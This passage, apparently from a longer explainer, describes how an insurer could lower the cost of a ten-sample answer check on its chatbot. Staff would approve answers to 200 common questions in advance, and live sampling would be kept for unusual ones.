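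Sampling can cost less when customers mostly ask the same questions. Suppose 200 standard questions make up most of the traffic and have the same answer for every customer with a given policy. The insurer could run the ten-sample check on each of them once, for about $30, before opening the chatbot to the public. Staff could then correct and approve all 200 answers, including those on which the samples agreed, and the chatbot could reuse the approved text until the policy changed. The insurer would pay for ten samples during a conversation only for unusual questions, which have no approved answer and which the model is more likely to get wrong.
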